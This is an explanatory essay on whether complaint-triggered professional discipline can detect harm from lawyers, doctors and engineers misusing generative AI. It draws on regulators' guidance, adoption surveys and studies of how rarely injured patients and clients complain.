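# Can Complaint-Triggered Enforcement Catch Harms from Professionals Misusing AI?

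## How professional discipline starts and what counts as misusing AI

Professional discipline is the system through which a licensing body investigates members of a profession who break its rules and, in serious cases, ends their right to practise. Lawyers, doctors and engineers all work under some form of it, largely because clients and patients can rarely judge the quality of the work. Enforcement is mostly complaint-triggered, meaning that the regulator opens a case because someone outside it has reported a professional. It therefore depends on somebody noticing that something went wrong. Generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or other content on request, now drafts legal briefs, clinical notes and engineering documents. Its errors may harm each client only slightly, surface years after the work, or go unnoticed. Whether complaints can catch such harms depends first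 on what a regulator has the power to punish and how it learns of a case.

### Who grants the licence and who can take it away

In the United States, the states license all three professions. California's lawyers answer to the State Bar of California, and disbarment, the heaviest penalty, involves several bodies. The hearing department of the State Bar Court found the constitutional lawyer John Eastman culpable of 10 of the 11 disciplinary charges against him and recommended disbarment in March 2024. The court's review department affirmed those findings in July 2025, and the California Supreme Court then disbarred him, according to the State Bar of California's *Attorney John Eastman Disbarred by the California Supreme Court*. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors, who mostly deal with clients directly, and the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers,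 who specialise in advocacy.

State medical boards license and discipline American doctors. Their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), has 69 member boards but no disciplinary power, as Sherman (2026) explains in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*. In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC) licenses and disciplines doctors for the whole country.

Licensing is patchier in engineering. American state boards license professional engineers, who take responsibility for drawings by putting their seal on them. Many other engineers, particularly those who work for manufacturers, need no licence and so have none that a board could revoke. Most engineering work in Britain requires no licence.

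The penalties have different names but are very similar. A regulator can reprimand a professional, impose conditions such as supervision or retraining, suspend their licence for a period, or remove them from the profession (called disbarment, striking off, erasure or revocation). In many systems, an independent tribunal or a court decides on the more severe penalties, rather than the regulator's own staff.

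### Discipline, negligence claims and court sanctions

One mistake can lead to several separate proceedings, including a negligence claim and professional discipline. In a negligence claim, the client sues for money and must prove that the professional fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner and that this caused a loss. Discipline doesn't require a loss, and its main purpose is to protect future clients. California law makes protection of the public "paramount" whenever it conflicts with other interests in licensing and discipline, as an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes.

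Court sanctions protect the proceedings before the judge, and they work differently from professional discipline. California's Senate Bill 574, signed in September 2026, is an example (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). It amends the state's rule on court filings to require lawyers to personally verify every citation they file. A judge who finds a breach may order a penalty or make the lawyer pay the other side's expenses, but only as much as deterrence requires. The lawyer can avoid the sanction by withdrawing or correcting the filing within 21 days. The bill also adds a duty to verify AI output to the statute governing the legal profession, and that duty has no such grace period. A lawyer who fixes a filing in time could therefore avoid the judge's penalty and still face discipline.

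Court and disciplinary proceedings can also run side by side. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a 2025 case in the English High Court, a solicitor and a barrister faced an application for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay expenses caused by their own conduct. The court also referred both lawyers to their regulators.

These proceedings distinguish between error, negligence and misconduct. An error is a wrong result, which even competent people regularly produce. Negligence is an error, or a whole course of conduct, that a reasonably competent practitioner would have avoided. Misconduct usually requires something more serious. In *Calhaem v General Medical Council* (2007), the High Court in London held that mere negligence is not misconduct, and that a single negligent act is less likely to amount to misconduct than several, unless it is particularly grave. The GMC's current approach is similar.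 Clinical Services Journal's *New GMC guidance on handling of fitness to practise concerns* reports that GMC decision-makers consider the context, how the doctor has responded, and how serious the concern is, with repeated behaviour counting against the doctor.

### Complaints and proactive reviews

At the GMC, for example, a patient, relative or employer sends in a concern, staff sift it at a stage called triage, and only some concerns go on to an investigation. In 2025 the GMC received eight complaints connected with AI, of which it closed six at triage and investigated two. Another six, about five doctors, arrived in the first half of 2026 (Patient Safety Learning, 2026). Triage takes staff time even when a complaint has no merit, and Atkinson (2026) warns in *Growing Risks for Regulators in the Age of AI* that chatbots now make long, legalistic complaints easy to write. Atkinson, who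 investigates cases for several British regulators, calls the evidence for a surge in complaints anecdotal.

A referral, meaning a report from a court, employer, colleague or other body, starts a case in the same way as a client's complaint. The SRA has learned of AI problems from senior judges and from solicitors who reported themselves. Such cases still count as complaint-triggered enforcement, because the regulator waits for someone else to report the problem.

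In a proactive review, by contrast, the regulator examines a professional's practice without any complaint. Some regulators do this through random audits. Ontario's medical regulator, the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, can send another doctor to read a sample of a colleague's patient records and discuss them. This is a work-product review, because the assessor looks at actual files. Other regulators run systems reviews, which check policies, training records and bookkeeping but not the professional work itself. A systems review can miss AI misuse, because a firm may have an excellent written policy on checking AI output that its staff ignore.

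### What counts as misuse of AI

For disciplinary purposes, professionals misuse AI when they use it in a way that breaches a duty of their profession, most often by relying on its output without adequate checking. Whether a use counts as misuse therefore depends on what the duty requires.

Regulators have mainly applied old duties to the new tools. Under the SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI*, issued in August 2026, solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it, must make sure that the authorities they cite are genuine and relevant, and may enter client information only into systems with suitable safeguards. Those who disregard the notice risk disciplinary action. From January 1, 2027, California lawyers will have comparable statutory duties under Senate Bill 574. They may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI, must take reasonable steps to verify output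 and correct mistakes, and must tell the court when they have used it in a document they submit. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, quoted in Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (2026), think that reasonable verification may mean confirming that a cited case exists, is still good law and supports the point.

Much of the guidance for lawyers elsewhere in the United States is advisory, as Esquire Deposition Solutions' *California Ethics Panel Turns Up the Heat on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, cover verification, disclosure and confidentiality, but the association is voluntary and cannot discipline anyone.

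Medical regulators also place responsibility on the professional. The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* makes doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* adds that doctors should satisfy themselves that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient and, in some situations, should obtain informed consent. American state boards can draw on the FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). In May 2026 the federation set up a workgroup to draft more detailed guidelines, with particular attention to tools that work with little or no supervision by a doctor (FSMB, 2026).

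Under these duties, AI-related conduct falls into three groups, which are careless reliance on a wrong output, concealing or lying about the use of AI, and careful use that still goes wrong. The first two are normally misconduct if they are serious enough, but careful use is not, though the client may lose just as much.

In *Ayinde*, the lawyers put false citations before the court because they had failed to check them. Under the judgment, referral to the regulator is likely to be appropriate whether a false citation came from using AI without proper checks or from somewhere else, so it does not depend on proof that AI was the cause. A lawyer who then lies to the judge about where the citation came from has been dishonest as well as careless, and regulators treat dishonesty far more severely. By contrast, a lawyer who uses AI for research, reads every case it finds and also runs a conventional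 search has breached no duty if both searches miss a recent judgment, even though the client may lose the case.

Suppose an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. A doctor who signs the note unread has relied on it carelessly. Altering the record later to hide the omission is concealment. A doctor who corrects two slips in the draft but misses a third that most colleagues would also have missed has made an error, which is probably not negligence. The careless doctor is the difficult case for a complaints system, because one unread note may not amount to misconduct, though a habit of signing notes unread might well do so, and a complaint from a single patient will usually reveal only one note.

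The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional society with no licensing powers, considered a hypothetical case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An experienced environmental engineer used unfamiliar AI tools to draft a report on groundwater contamination and to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory look, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in them. The board called the handling of the plans "misuse of the tool" and unethical, though nobody had built anything from them and nobody was hurt.

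The board found that the engineer had acted partly unethically even in the carefully checked report, by putting the client's private information into an open tool without permission and by leaving out technical citations. The board also relied on the society's definition of "responsible charge", the personal control that an engineer must have over sealed work. Under that definition, reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough, so even a careful engineer could misuse AI by joining the design process only at the end.

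The board concluded that the engineer had no general obligation to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, but it recommended openness where AI plays a large part. Silence about AI is therefore not always concealment. It is a breach where a rule requires disclosure, as the California statute will for court documents. A professional who gives a false answer to a direct question about AI use also commits a breach.

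### How many professionals use AI at work

AI use is now common enough in all three professions that misuse could be common too. Estimates of the share of lawyers who use AI range from about half to more than four-fifths. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) covers more than 700 lawyers. In a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am in September and October 2025, 69% used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier, according to the ABA Journal. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that most firms in that survey still had no formal AI policy or training programme.

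A nationally representative survey of American workers gives lower and less steady numbers. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, put use in legal occupations at 65% in the first quarter of 2026 and 53% in the second. Use is unlikely to have fallen that much in three months. The survey reaches about 5,000 people a quarter, and probably only a few dozen of them work in law, so its estimates for law are imprecise. The legal category also includes paralegals and other legal staff. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, treat their estimates as a lower bound because people may not notice AI features built into ordinary software.

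In early 2026, 72% of American doctors used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The association's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. Doctors most often used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care (39%); 28% used it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% to assist with diagnosis.

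Use is lower among British general practitioners (GPs). Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) puts it at 25%, with 95% reporting no professional training in it. A larger poll of more than 2,100 GPs found that 28% used AI tools and 11% relied on tools they had obtained independently, according to Healthcare Management's *Over quarter of GPs use AI*. The GMC received very few AI complaints by comparison, only eight in 2025 across all types of doctor. The number could be that low because doctors are careful and errors are harmless, or because patients never learn that AI was used in their care.

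The evidence on engineers is more limited. Bick and colleagues found that 63% of American workers in architecture and engineering occupations used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 30% in the third quarter of 2024, but this group includes architects and many unlicensed engineers. *A Transformative Era*, published by the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations, reports an undated survey in which almost 30% of the structural engineers surveyed used AI tools weekly or daily. Their uses ranged from internal administration to design optimisation, and only design optimisation can put an error into a structure.

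## The steps between a harm and a sanction

The GMC's handful of AI complaints may mean that misuse by doctors mostly goes unreported. The case for thinking so, in medicine as in law and engineering, has four premises:

1. Discipline starts mainly from complaints.
2. A complaint needs someone who notices the harm, traces it to the professional and reports it.
3. AI errors are less likely than other errors to pass those steps.
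4. No other source of reports fills the gap.

If all four are true, regulators that wait for complaints will catch a smaller share of the harm from misuse of AI than of other professional harm. A weaker argument applies even if AI errors are as easy to spot as ordinary professional errors. If complaints catch only a few per cent of ordinary errors, they will miss most AI errors too. Whether AI errors are harder to spot, and whether courts, employers or auditors report what clients miss, depends on the profession. Regulators' reliance on complaints and the burden of complaining on clients are older problems that researchers have studied for longer.

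### Where disciplinary cases come from

According to the New Jersey Office of Attorney Ethics' *Annual Report 2024*, the discipline of a lawyer usually begins with a grievance, the state's term for a complaint. Grievances come from clients, other lawyers, judges and the office itself, so the term also covers referrals. Of the 122 lawyers who received final discipline in 2024, 14 came to the office's attention through bank overdraft notices and 16 through random audits of client accounts. The other 92, three-quarters of the total, came to its attention in other ways, such as a grievance, a criminal conviction or discipline in another state.

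Complaints probably matter even more in most of the United States, since only eight other states ran random audit programmes that year. New Jersey's two programmes also cover only clients' money. A lawyer who files AI-drafted briefs without reading them could pass both, so the state relies on complaints to learn of bad legal work.

The GMC's cases against doctors likewise start with a concern from someone outside.

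### Five steps that all have to succeed

Between a harm and a sanction lie five steps, and the chance of a sanction is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

**chance of a sanction = notice × trace × report × investigate × prove**

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. "Report", for example, is the chance that someone who has noticed a harm and knows who caused it will tell the regulator. The formula therefore holds even when the steps influence one another, as they often do.

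Suppose an AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a clinical note. The doctor signs the note without reading it, and months later a different doctor prescribes penicillin.

*Notice.* The patient has to recognise the reaction as a harm. A severe reaction is hard to miss, but a patient may attribute a rash to the infection. Some harm is invisible, meaning that the person who suffers it cannot recognise it or cannot trace it to the professional's work. A client whose contract lacks a useful clause may never find out.

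*Trace.* The patient has to connect the reaction with the unread note, though the obvious person to blame is the doctor who wrote the prescription. This step is harder when harm appears long after the work that caused it, because the client may have changed advisers by then.

*Report.* The patient has to think a complaint is worth the trouble. Diffuse harm often goes unreported because each of the many people affected loses too little to act, even if they all know who is responsible.

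*Investigate.* The regulator has to take the case on. The GMC closed six of its eight AI complaints at triage.

*Prove.* The regulator has to show a breach to the standard its rules require. In New Jersey that standard is "clear and convincing evidence", which is stricter than the balance of probabilities usually used in negligence claims. In the allergy case, the regulator would have to show that the doctor signed the note without reading it, but the signed note would look the same if the doctor had read it.

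A judge, colleague or insurer can take the client's place in the first three steps, but somebody has to complete them, because the chance of a sanction is the product of the five steps' success rates and can't exceed the lowest one. If people notice only 5% of a certain kind of harm and each later step succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of a sanction is about 3.3%. Perfecting all four later steps would raise it only to 5%, whereas doubling the rate of noticing would raise it to 6.6%. A simpler complaint form or a larger team of investigators does little about harm that nobody notices. The chance of a sanction can also be small when no single step has a very low success rate. If all five steps succeed half the time, about 3% of cases end in a sanction.

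### How many injuries lead to a complaint

The best evidence on the early steps comes from medicine, because reviewers can reread hospital records, judge which patients were injured by treatment, and look for those patients in the complaint files. This method measures the notice, trace and report steps together.

Bismark, Brennan and Paterson (2006), in *Relationship Between Complaints and Quality of Care in New Zealand*, linked a national review of hospital records from 1998 to complaints made to the Health and Disability Commissioner, an independent ombudsman. The reviewers had found 850 adverse events, or injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. Three of them (0.4%) led to a complaint. Of the 48 that were both serious and preventable, two (4%) led to a complaint.

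With only two complaints out of 48, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The data are from 1998, before complaining online was routine, and they cover a single complaints body, so they leave out patients who complained only to their hospital. The finding that most injuries never reached the Commissioner still holds, because even a 14% rate would leave six in seven serious preventable injuries without a complaint.

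These rates are per injury, but regulators discipline people. A doctor who signs every AI-drafted note unread may injure several patients, and only one of them needs to complain. If each injury independently had the same chance of leading to a complaint as in New Zealand, a doctor would have to cause 17 serious preventable injuries, or nearly 200 adverse events of all kinds, before a complaint became more likely than not. Complaints can therefore catch persistent offenders, but typically after many people have been hurt.

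Few patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals in 1984 filed malpractice claims, even though they could have won money. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the records of 31,429 patients from that year with malpractice claims across the state. Reviewers concluded that negligence had injured 280 of the patients, and eight of those 280 filed a claim. After weighting to represent the whole state, the rate was 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

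Suing is slow and expensive, so that figure might reflect the American courts more than the patients. New Zealand allows a cleaner test because its national insurer compensates patients without requiring proof of negligence, and few claimants use a lawyer. Even so, Bismark, Brennan and colleagues (2006), in *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury*, found that only 6 of 210 eligible patients claimed (2.9%), or 10 of 210 (4.8%) under the insurer's more generous view of eligibility. Their explanations are that awards are modest, that some patients want an apology or an explanation more than money, and that many may not know their care injured them, because it is hard to tell a treatment injury from the progress of a serious illness.

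Claiming compensation is easier still in Sweden. It costs nothing and has no legal consequences for the doctor, and providers must tell injured patients about their right to compensation. In *Only 8% of major preventable adverse events after hip arthroplasty*, Magnéli, Unbeck and colleagues (2019) reviewed the records of 1,998 patients who had hip replacements between 2009 and 2011. They found major preventable harm in 744 of them. Only an estimated 8% of patients with such harm claimed (confidence interval 1% to 15%), though this rate is higher than the others.

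Staff reports also miss most harms. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, searched informal complaints, formal complaints, legal claims and staff incident reports for 498 adverse events from 2004 at 14 Dutch hospitals. They found 18 (3.6%) in at least one of the four sources.

None of these percentages is the share of misconduct that goes unpunished. Competent doctors cannot prevent every adverse event, and when a patient doesn't complain about an unavoidable complication, no misconduct has gone unreported. The Harvard figure, which is below 2%, comes closest to what a regulator would want to know because the study's reviewers looked specifically for negligence.

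### What people do when they know they were harmed

Surveys isolate the decision to report by asking people who already believe that something went wrong whether they complained. *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events* (Hotvedt and Førde, 2013) used answers from nearly 13,000 people aged 30 and over in the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø. About one in ten said they had at some time suffered serious consequences from inadequate examination or treatment. Most blamed a particular doctor, so they had noticed a harm and, rightly or wrongly, attributed it to someone. About 40% considered complaining and more than a quarter complained orally, but only 7% of the men and 14% of the women complained in writing.

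Dividing the New Zealand rate by the Norwegian one would give a poor estimate of how many patients never notice their injuries. The Norwegians could have complained to anyone in the health service, while the New Zealand researchers counted only complaints to one national body.

A more recent British survey found somewhat more willingness to complain. Crocker, Cromwell and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care*, analysed interviews with about 10,000 people in 2021 and 2022. Of those interviewed, 9.7% said that National Health Service (NHS) care, or a lack of access to it, had harmed them in the previous three years. Of these, 17% made a formal complaint and 2.1% claimed compensation, while two-thirds told other people about it. Most of these complaints were not the kind that leads to discipline, because NHS complaints normally go to the hospital or practice.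 Patients' priorities help explain the low numbers. Thana (2025) reports that 44% of harmed patients wanted treatment or care to put things right, while only 20% wanted an investigation, the main thing a regulator offers.

Clients of lawyers behave in much the same way. A literature review by the Legal Services Board (2022), which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, cites a 2019 survey in which 7% of clients were dissatisfied with their main provider and 37% of those did nothing about it. Legal Futures' *Most consumers think they should keep interest from client accounts* (2026) reports the newest figures, from an annual survey of 3,802 people who had recently used legal services. In a year, the share of dissatisfied clients who did nothing rose from 28% to 40%, and the share who complained formally to their firm fell from 20% to 14%. These changes may be partly noise, because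 nine in ten clients were satisfied, which leaves at most a few hundred who were dissatisfied. Only half of all clients said they knew how to complain. The most common reason for not complaining to the provider was worry about how it would react.

High satisfaction is weak evidence of good legal work. Clients in the same survey were happiest with will writing and powers of attorney. Faults in those documents often come to light only after the client has died or lost the capacity to make decisions, and can no longer complain.

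Complaining also takes skill. *Factors influencing the nature of client complaint behaviour* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with five clients of British vets and five mediators of disputes between clients and vets. One client knew how to complain from working in the NHS, another found the online process confusing, and a mediator said that many clients did not know their practice had a complaints policy. The sample is small and covers only vets, but people who have tried to complain about a law firm would recognise the obstacles. Chatbots that draft complaints could remove some of these obstacles, though Atkinson worries that they will flood regulators. They would make clients more likely to report a harm without necessarily helping them notice it.

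### Who complains and who does not

Some people harmed by professionals are less likely to complain than others. The New Zealand complaints study compared 398 complainants with 847 injured patients who had not complained, so its findings here rest on much larger numbers than the three matched complaints. The odds ratio was 0.2 for elderly patients, meaning that their odds of complaining were a fifth as high as the comparison group's. It was 0.3 both for patients of Pacific ethnicity and for people in the most deprived areas. All three differences were statistically significant, but the estimate for Pacific patients was imprecise (confidence interval 0.1 to 0.9).

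Compensation claims in New Zealand followed the same pattern. The odds ratio for claiming was 0.20 for elderly patients, 0.36 for the most deprived fifth of areas, 0.47 for Māori patients and 0.26 for Pacific patients. In Sweden, an estimated 13% of patients with major preventable harm after planned hip surgery filed a claim, compared with 0.3% after emergency surgery. The emergency patients had a median age of 84, compared with 73 for the planned-surgery patients, and Magnéli and colleagues suggest that they may have been less able to take in information about the insurer and act on it.

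In the Tromsø survey, by contrast, neither age nor education made a significant difference to whether people who believed their care had harmed them complained in writing, though women were about twice as likely to do so as men. Inequality may enter earlier, in whether patients realise that their care was at fault. Norway may also be different, and the survey had only 122 written complaints, too few to rule out moderate effects.

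The New Zealand pattern is worrying because disadvantaged people seem to suffer more harm to begin with. In the British survey, 16.7% of people in the lowest social grade reported harm from the NHS, against 5.5% in the highest. A regulator that relies mainly on complaints to find errors may therefore learn least about the groups with the most harm, and a careless doctor with mostly old and poor patients runs less risk of sanction than one with young, prosperous patients.

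### From grievance to discipline in New Jersey

Once a complaint arrives, the regulator handles the remaining steps. New Jersey's 2024 figures for lawyers give a sense of how many cases drop out.

| Stage | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Grievances received | 2,925 |
| Grievances declined | 1,769 |
| New investigations | 867 |
| Minor cases diverted from discipline, mostly to education | 94 |
| Formal complaints filed | 216 |
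| Lawyers who received final discipline | 122 |

These rows do not follow one cohort of cases. The year began with 815 investigations and 213 formal complaints carried over from earlier years. Hearings that ended in 2024 were on average 497 days old if the state office ran them and 610 days old if local volunteer committees did, so many of the 122 lawyers were answering for grievances from 2023 or before. Some rows also count grievances while others count lawyers, and one lawyer can receive several grievances. The number of disciplined lawyers is about 4% of the number of grievances, but that is not the chance that a given grievance will end in discipline.

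Most grievances fail at the start. The system must decline a grievance if the alleged facts, even if true, would not be unethical, or if the court has no jurisdiction over the lawyer. It may send fee disputes to arbitration. It may also decline a grievance that involves a pending lawsuit and invite the person to return when the case is over, unless the facts clearly show a provable violation or a threat of imminent harm to the public. A citation to a made-up court decision could probably meet that exception because anyone can check whether the decision exists. A client who suspects that AI has misread a real precedent might have to wait for the lawsuit to end.

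For the cases that go further, investigators need clear and convincing evidence, and they dismiss a matter when they see no reasonable prospect of getting it. They completed 964 investigations in 2024, and formal complaints and diversions together came to about a third of that number. Money offences other than knowing misappropriation were the main ground in 32% of final discipline cases, while careless work (gross neglect, lack of diligence and poor communication) accounted for 13%. Failing to read AI output would most naturally belong in the second group, unless the lawyer also lied about it.

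Not every declined grievance is misconduct that went unpunished. The Harvard researchers found that most malpractice claims in their sample did not involve a negligent injury. Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, compare the poor match between claims and negligence to screening for a rare disease, where a good test can still flag mostly healthy people. In the unweighted Harvard counts, patients with a negligent injury were roughly 20 times as likely to claim as other patients, but there were more than 100 times as many other patients. A regulator could therefore reject most complaints and still reject few valid ones. If that is broadly true in New Jersey, most unpunished misconduct never reaches the regulator.

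### Whether complaints catch the worst harm

Defenders of complaints can accept these figures and reply that the missing cases are mostly minor. If people tend to complain about serious harms and let slight ones go, a complaints system will concentrate on the most serious cases, and regulators won't have to pay anyone to search for them.

The New Zealand evidence supports this up to a point. The odds of a complaint were 11 times as high after a serious permanent injury as after a temporary one, and 18 times as high after a death. Two of the three matched complaints concerned serious preventable injuries, which made up only about 6% of adverse events. The researchers concluded that complaints offer a valuable "window" on serious threats to patient safety. Severity also matters to people who sue. *Understanding the factors that shape patient choices in bringing a claim* describes a 1990s survey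 of 227 patients taking legal action against the NHS, in which more than 70% said that being severely affected by the harm was the key factor in their decision.

Yet a system can over-represent severe harm and still miss most of it. In New Zealand, 46 of the 48 serious preventable injuries led to no complaint. Swedish patients claimed for only 37 of 150 infections around a new hip joint, although this complication is severe and obvious and the insurer almost always pays. Greater severity also doesn't always make people more likely to act. After a death, New Zealand patients' families were much more likely to complain, but a compensation claim was less likely, probably because there was little money to gain.

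Complaint files also contain much besides severe harm. *An analysis of complaints about hospital care in the Republic of Ireland* covers 641 complaints from late 2019, of which 48% reported no harm and 2% reported permanent injury or death. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* counts 1,816 complaints in a primary-care network that had almost 1.7 million visits in 2021. It classes only 17.5% of them as clinical and more than half as operational. Patients can judge a long wait or a rude receptionist far more easily than a diagnosis.

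Whether patients file a claim may depend as much on how visible the harm is as on how severe it is. Swedish patients claimed for a quarter of the joint infections but for only 6 of 274 dislocations and 1 of 190 pressure sores. The reviewers had classed all of these injuries as major and preventable. A patient with an infected hip knows that something went wrong with the operation, but a pressure sore can seem like a normal part of being old and ill.

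The reply also relies on the worst harm revealing the worst conduct, but it often doesn't, because much of the outcome depends on luck. Two doctors may sign AI-drafted notes unread for a year, and only one may have a patient who is harmed because a note omits an allergy. Both put future patients at the same risk, but only one is likely to face a complaint.

Complaints are more useful as warnings than as a way of finding offenders. If many professionals use the same AI tool and it makes the same mistake for all of them, one well-documented case can alert a regulator to a problem that affects thousands of clients. The regulator can then publish guidance, as the SRA did with its warning notice, but it still would not know which other solicitors had made the same mistake.

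## Whether AI errors are harder to notice than ordinary errors

The patients in New Zealand, New York and Sweden who never complained or filed a claim had suffered ordinary errors, made without generative AI. AI gives complaint-based regulators a new problem only if its harmful errors are less likely than ordinary ones to lead to a sanction. The error rates of AI scribes and legal research tools affect how much harm occurs, but a tool that errs less often than a person could still make mistakes that are harder to spot.

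### Diffuse, delayed and invisible harm

Diffuse, delayed and invisible harms each mainly interfere with a different step in making a complaint. Diffuse harm discourages reporting because each person's loss is smaller than the trouble of complaining, however large the total loss.

From 1999 the British government compensated former coal miners for lung disease and for hand injuries from vibrating tools, and also paid their solicitors' fees. Some firms still kept part of the miners' money, often a few hundred pounds per miner. Many people complained after John Mann, a member of parliament, campaigned about the deductions. In 2008 the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, the independent body that hears the most serious cases against solicitors, struck off two partners at Beresfords, a firm that had earned more than £100 million from the schemes.

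Harm that appears late is harder to trace to the professional who caused it. By then, the professional may have retired, or the firm may have closed and destroyed its files, which also makes a breach harder to prove. In the English case *Ross v Caunters* (1979), solicitors sent a client his will to sign without warning him that a beneficiary's spouse must not witness it. One beneficiary's husband witnessed it, which voided her gift, and she found out only after the client had died.

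According to the Legal Ombudsman's *2025/26 annual complaints data and insight*, complaints about errors in wills often become more serious when the errors emerge after death. The Ombudsman handles complaints about poor service from lawyers in England and Wales, and it can award compensation but cannot discipline anyone.

When harm is invisible, complaint-triggered enforcement usually fails at the first step, because the victim doesn't notice the harm. Ian Paterson, an English breast surgeon, told patients that they had cancer, or a high risk of it, when they did not, and operated on them needlessly. A court convicted him of wounding in 2017. A patient who believes that an operation saved her life has no reason to complain about it, whether her doctor deliberately deceived her, as Paterson did, or honestly misread a scan.

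One error can have more than one of these qualities. Miners who didn't know that the government was already paying their solicitor suffered a loss that was both invisible and diffuse. Distinguishing them is still useful because the remedies differ. A simpler complaint form makes a small loss more worth reporting, and keeping files longer helps people trace old mistakes. But a patient who wrongly thinks her treatment went well needs somebody else to check the work.

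### A $200 loss for each of 500 clients

Suppose a lawyer uses an AI drafting tool on contracts for 500 clients, and the tool leaves out a clause worth $200 to each of them. If each client has a 0.1% chance of noticing and complaining, the chance that none of them complains is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Together the clients have lost $100,000, and the regulator will probably never hear about it. One client who had lost the whole $100,000 would be far more likely to notice.

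Even if somebody complains, the regulator may not take the case on. The SRA received 15,914 reports about solicitors in the year to October 2025 and referred 2,673 matters, about one in six, for investigation (Rose, 2026, *SRA: Tribunal shortcomings and record reports about solicitors*). If complaints about the missing clause were referred at the same rate, the chance of an investigation would be about 8%. It would probably be lower for such a small loss.

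These results depend heavily on the assumed 0.1%:

| Each client's chance of noticing and complaining | Chance that none of the 500 complains |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% |
| 0.2% | 37% |
| 0.4% | 13% |
| 1% | 0.7% |

In New Zealand, 0.4% of adverse events led to a complaint. People are probably less likely to complain about a missing $200 than about an injury, but if the 0.4% rate applied, at least one of the 500 would probably complain. The calculation also assumes that clients act independently. If they tend to find out together, for instance from a news report, complaints will cluster and the chance of no complaints will be higher than the table shows for the same average rate.

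A lawyer using a faulty paper template could cause the same loss. AI makes the problem worse if it lets one lawyer repeat a mistake across more clients, or if it lowers each client's chance of noticing it.

### What may make AI errors harder to see

Clients of lawyers, like patients, mostly complain about things they can judge for themselves. Poor communication made up 24% of the complaint types brought to the Legal Ombudsman in 2025/26, delay 22% and failure to advise 19%. Among the types that the ombudsman upheld, poor communication accounted for 25% and failure to advise for only 9%. AI tools can produce clear letters quickly, so lawyers who rely on them could remove the most common grounds for complaint without giving better advice. A lawyer who doesn't understand a subject often writes a muddled draft, which a careful reader can recognize as a warning sign, but wrong AI text usually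 reads as well as correct text. AI could plausibly make errors harder to notice in this way, but the effect on the number of complaints is unknown.

The professional using an AI tool is the first person who could catch its mistakes, but people tend to accept automated output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

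The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have read those images alone. The groups were also small. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of any tool a hospital would knowingly buy, although over-trust could be worse with a tool that rarely errs, because its users have less reason to stay alert. The experiment is good evidence that experts accept wrong output. Its bigger limitation here is that it doesn't show whether they would have accepted the same error from a person, and supervisors also approve junior colleagues' mistakes.

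When many practices use the same tool, a mistake in it can affect all of them. In 2016 the British medicines regulator announced that non-generative software in many English GP practices had been miscalculating patients' risk of heart disease, in some cases since 2009. Some patients may have taken drugs they didn't need while others missed treatment they needed, and hardly any of them could have known.

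Shared tools also weaken second opinions. A client who takes a faulty contract to another lawyer may get the same wrong answer if the second lawyer uses the same software. An error that a whole profession makes can look like normal practice, which makes it harder to prove that any one member breached a duty.

Suppose ten firms each use the faulty drafting tool for 500 clients. The chance that at least one firm draws a complaint is more than 99%, but each firm still has a 61% chance of facing no complaint, so on average about six of the ten would face none. If the firms were in different American states, each state's regulator might see an isolated error or nothing.

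### What may make AI errors easier to see

Some AI errors are among the easiest professional errors to prove. A fabricated citation refers to a court decision that doesn't exist, and anyone with a legal database can check it in minutes. When a lawyer advises a client to settle for too little, however, the client never learns what a court would have awarded, and experts may disagree about whether the advice was bad. The Legal Ombudsman's *2024/25 annual complaints data and insight* reports that in criminal law the ombudsman upheld a failure to advise in only 11 of 189 resolved complaints. Complaints are a poor way of catching bad human judgement, so an AI error doesn't have to be very visible to be caught more often.

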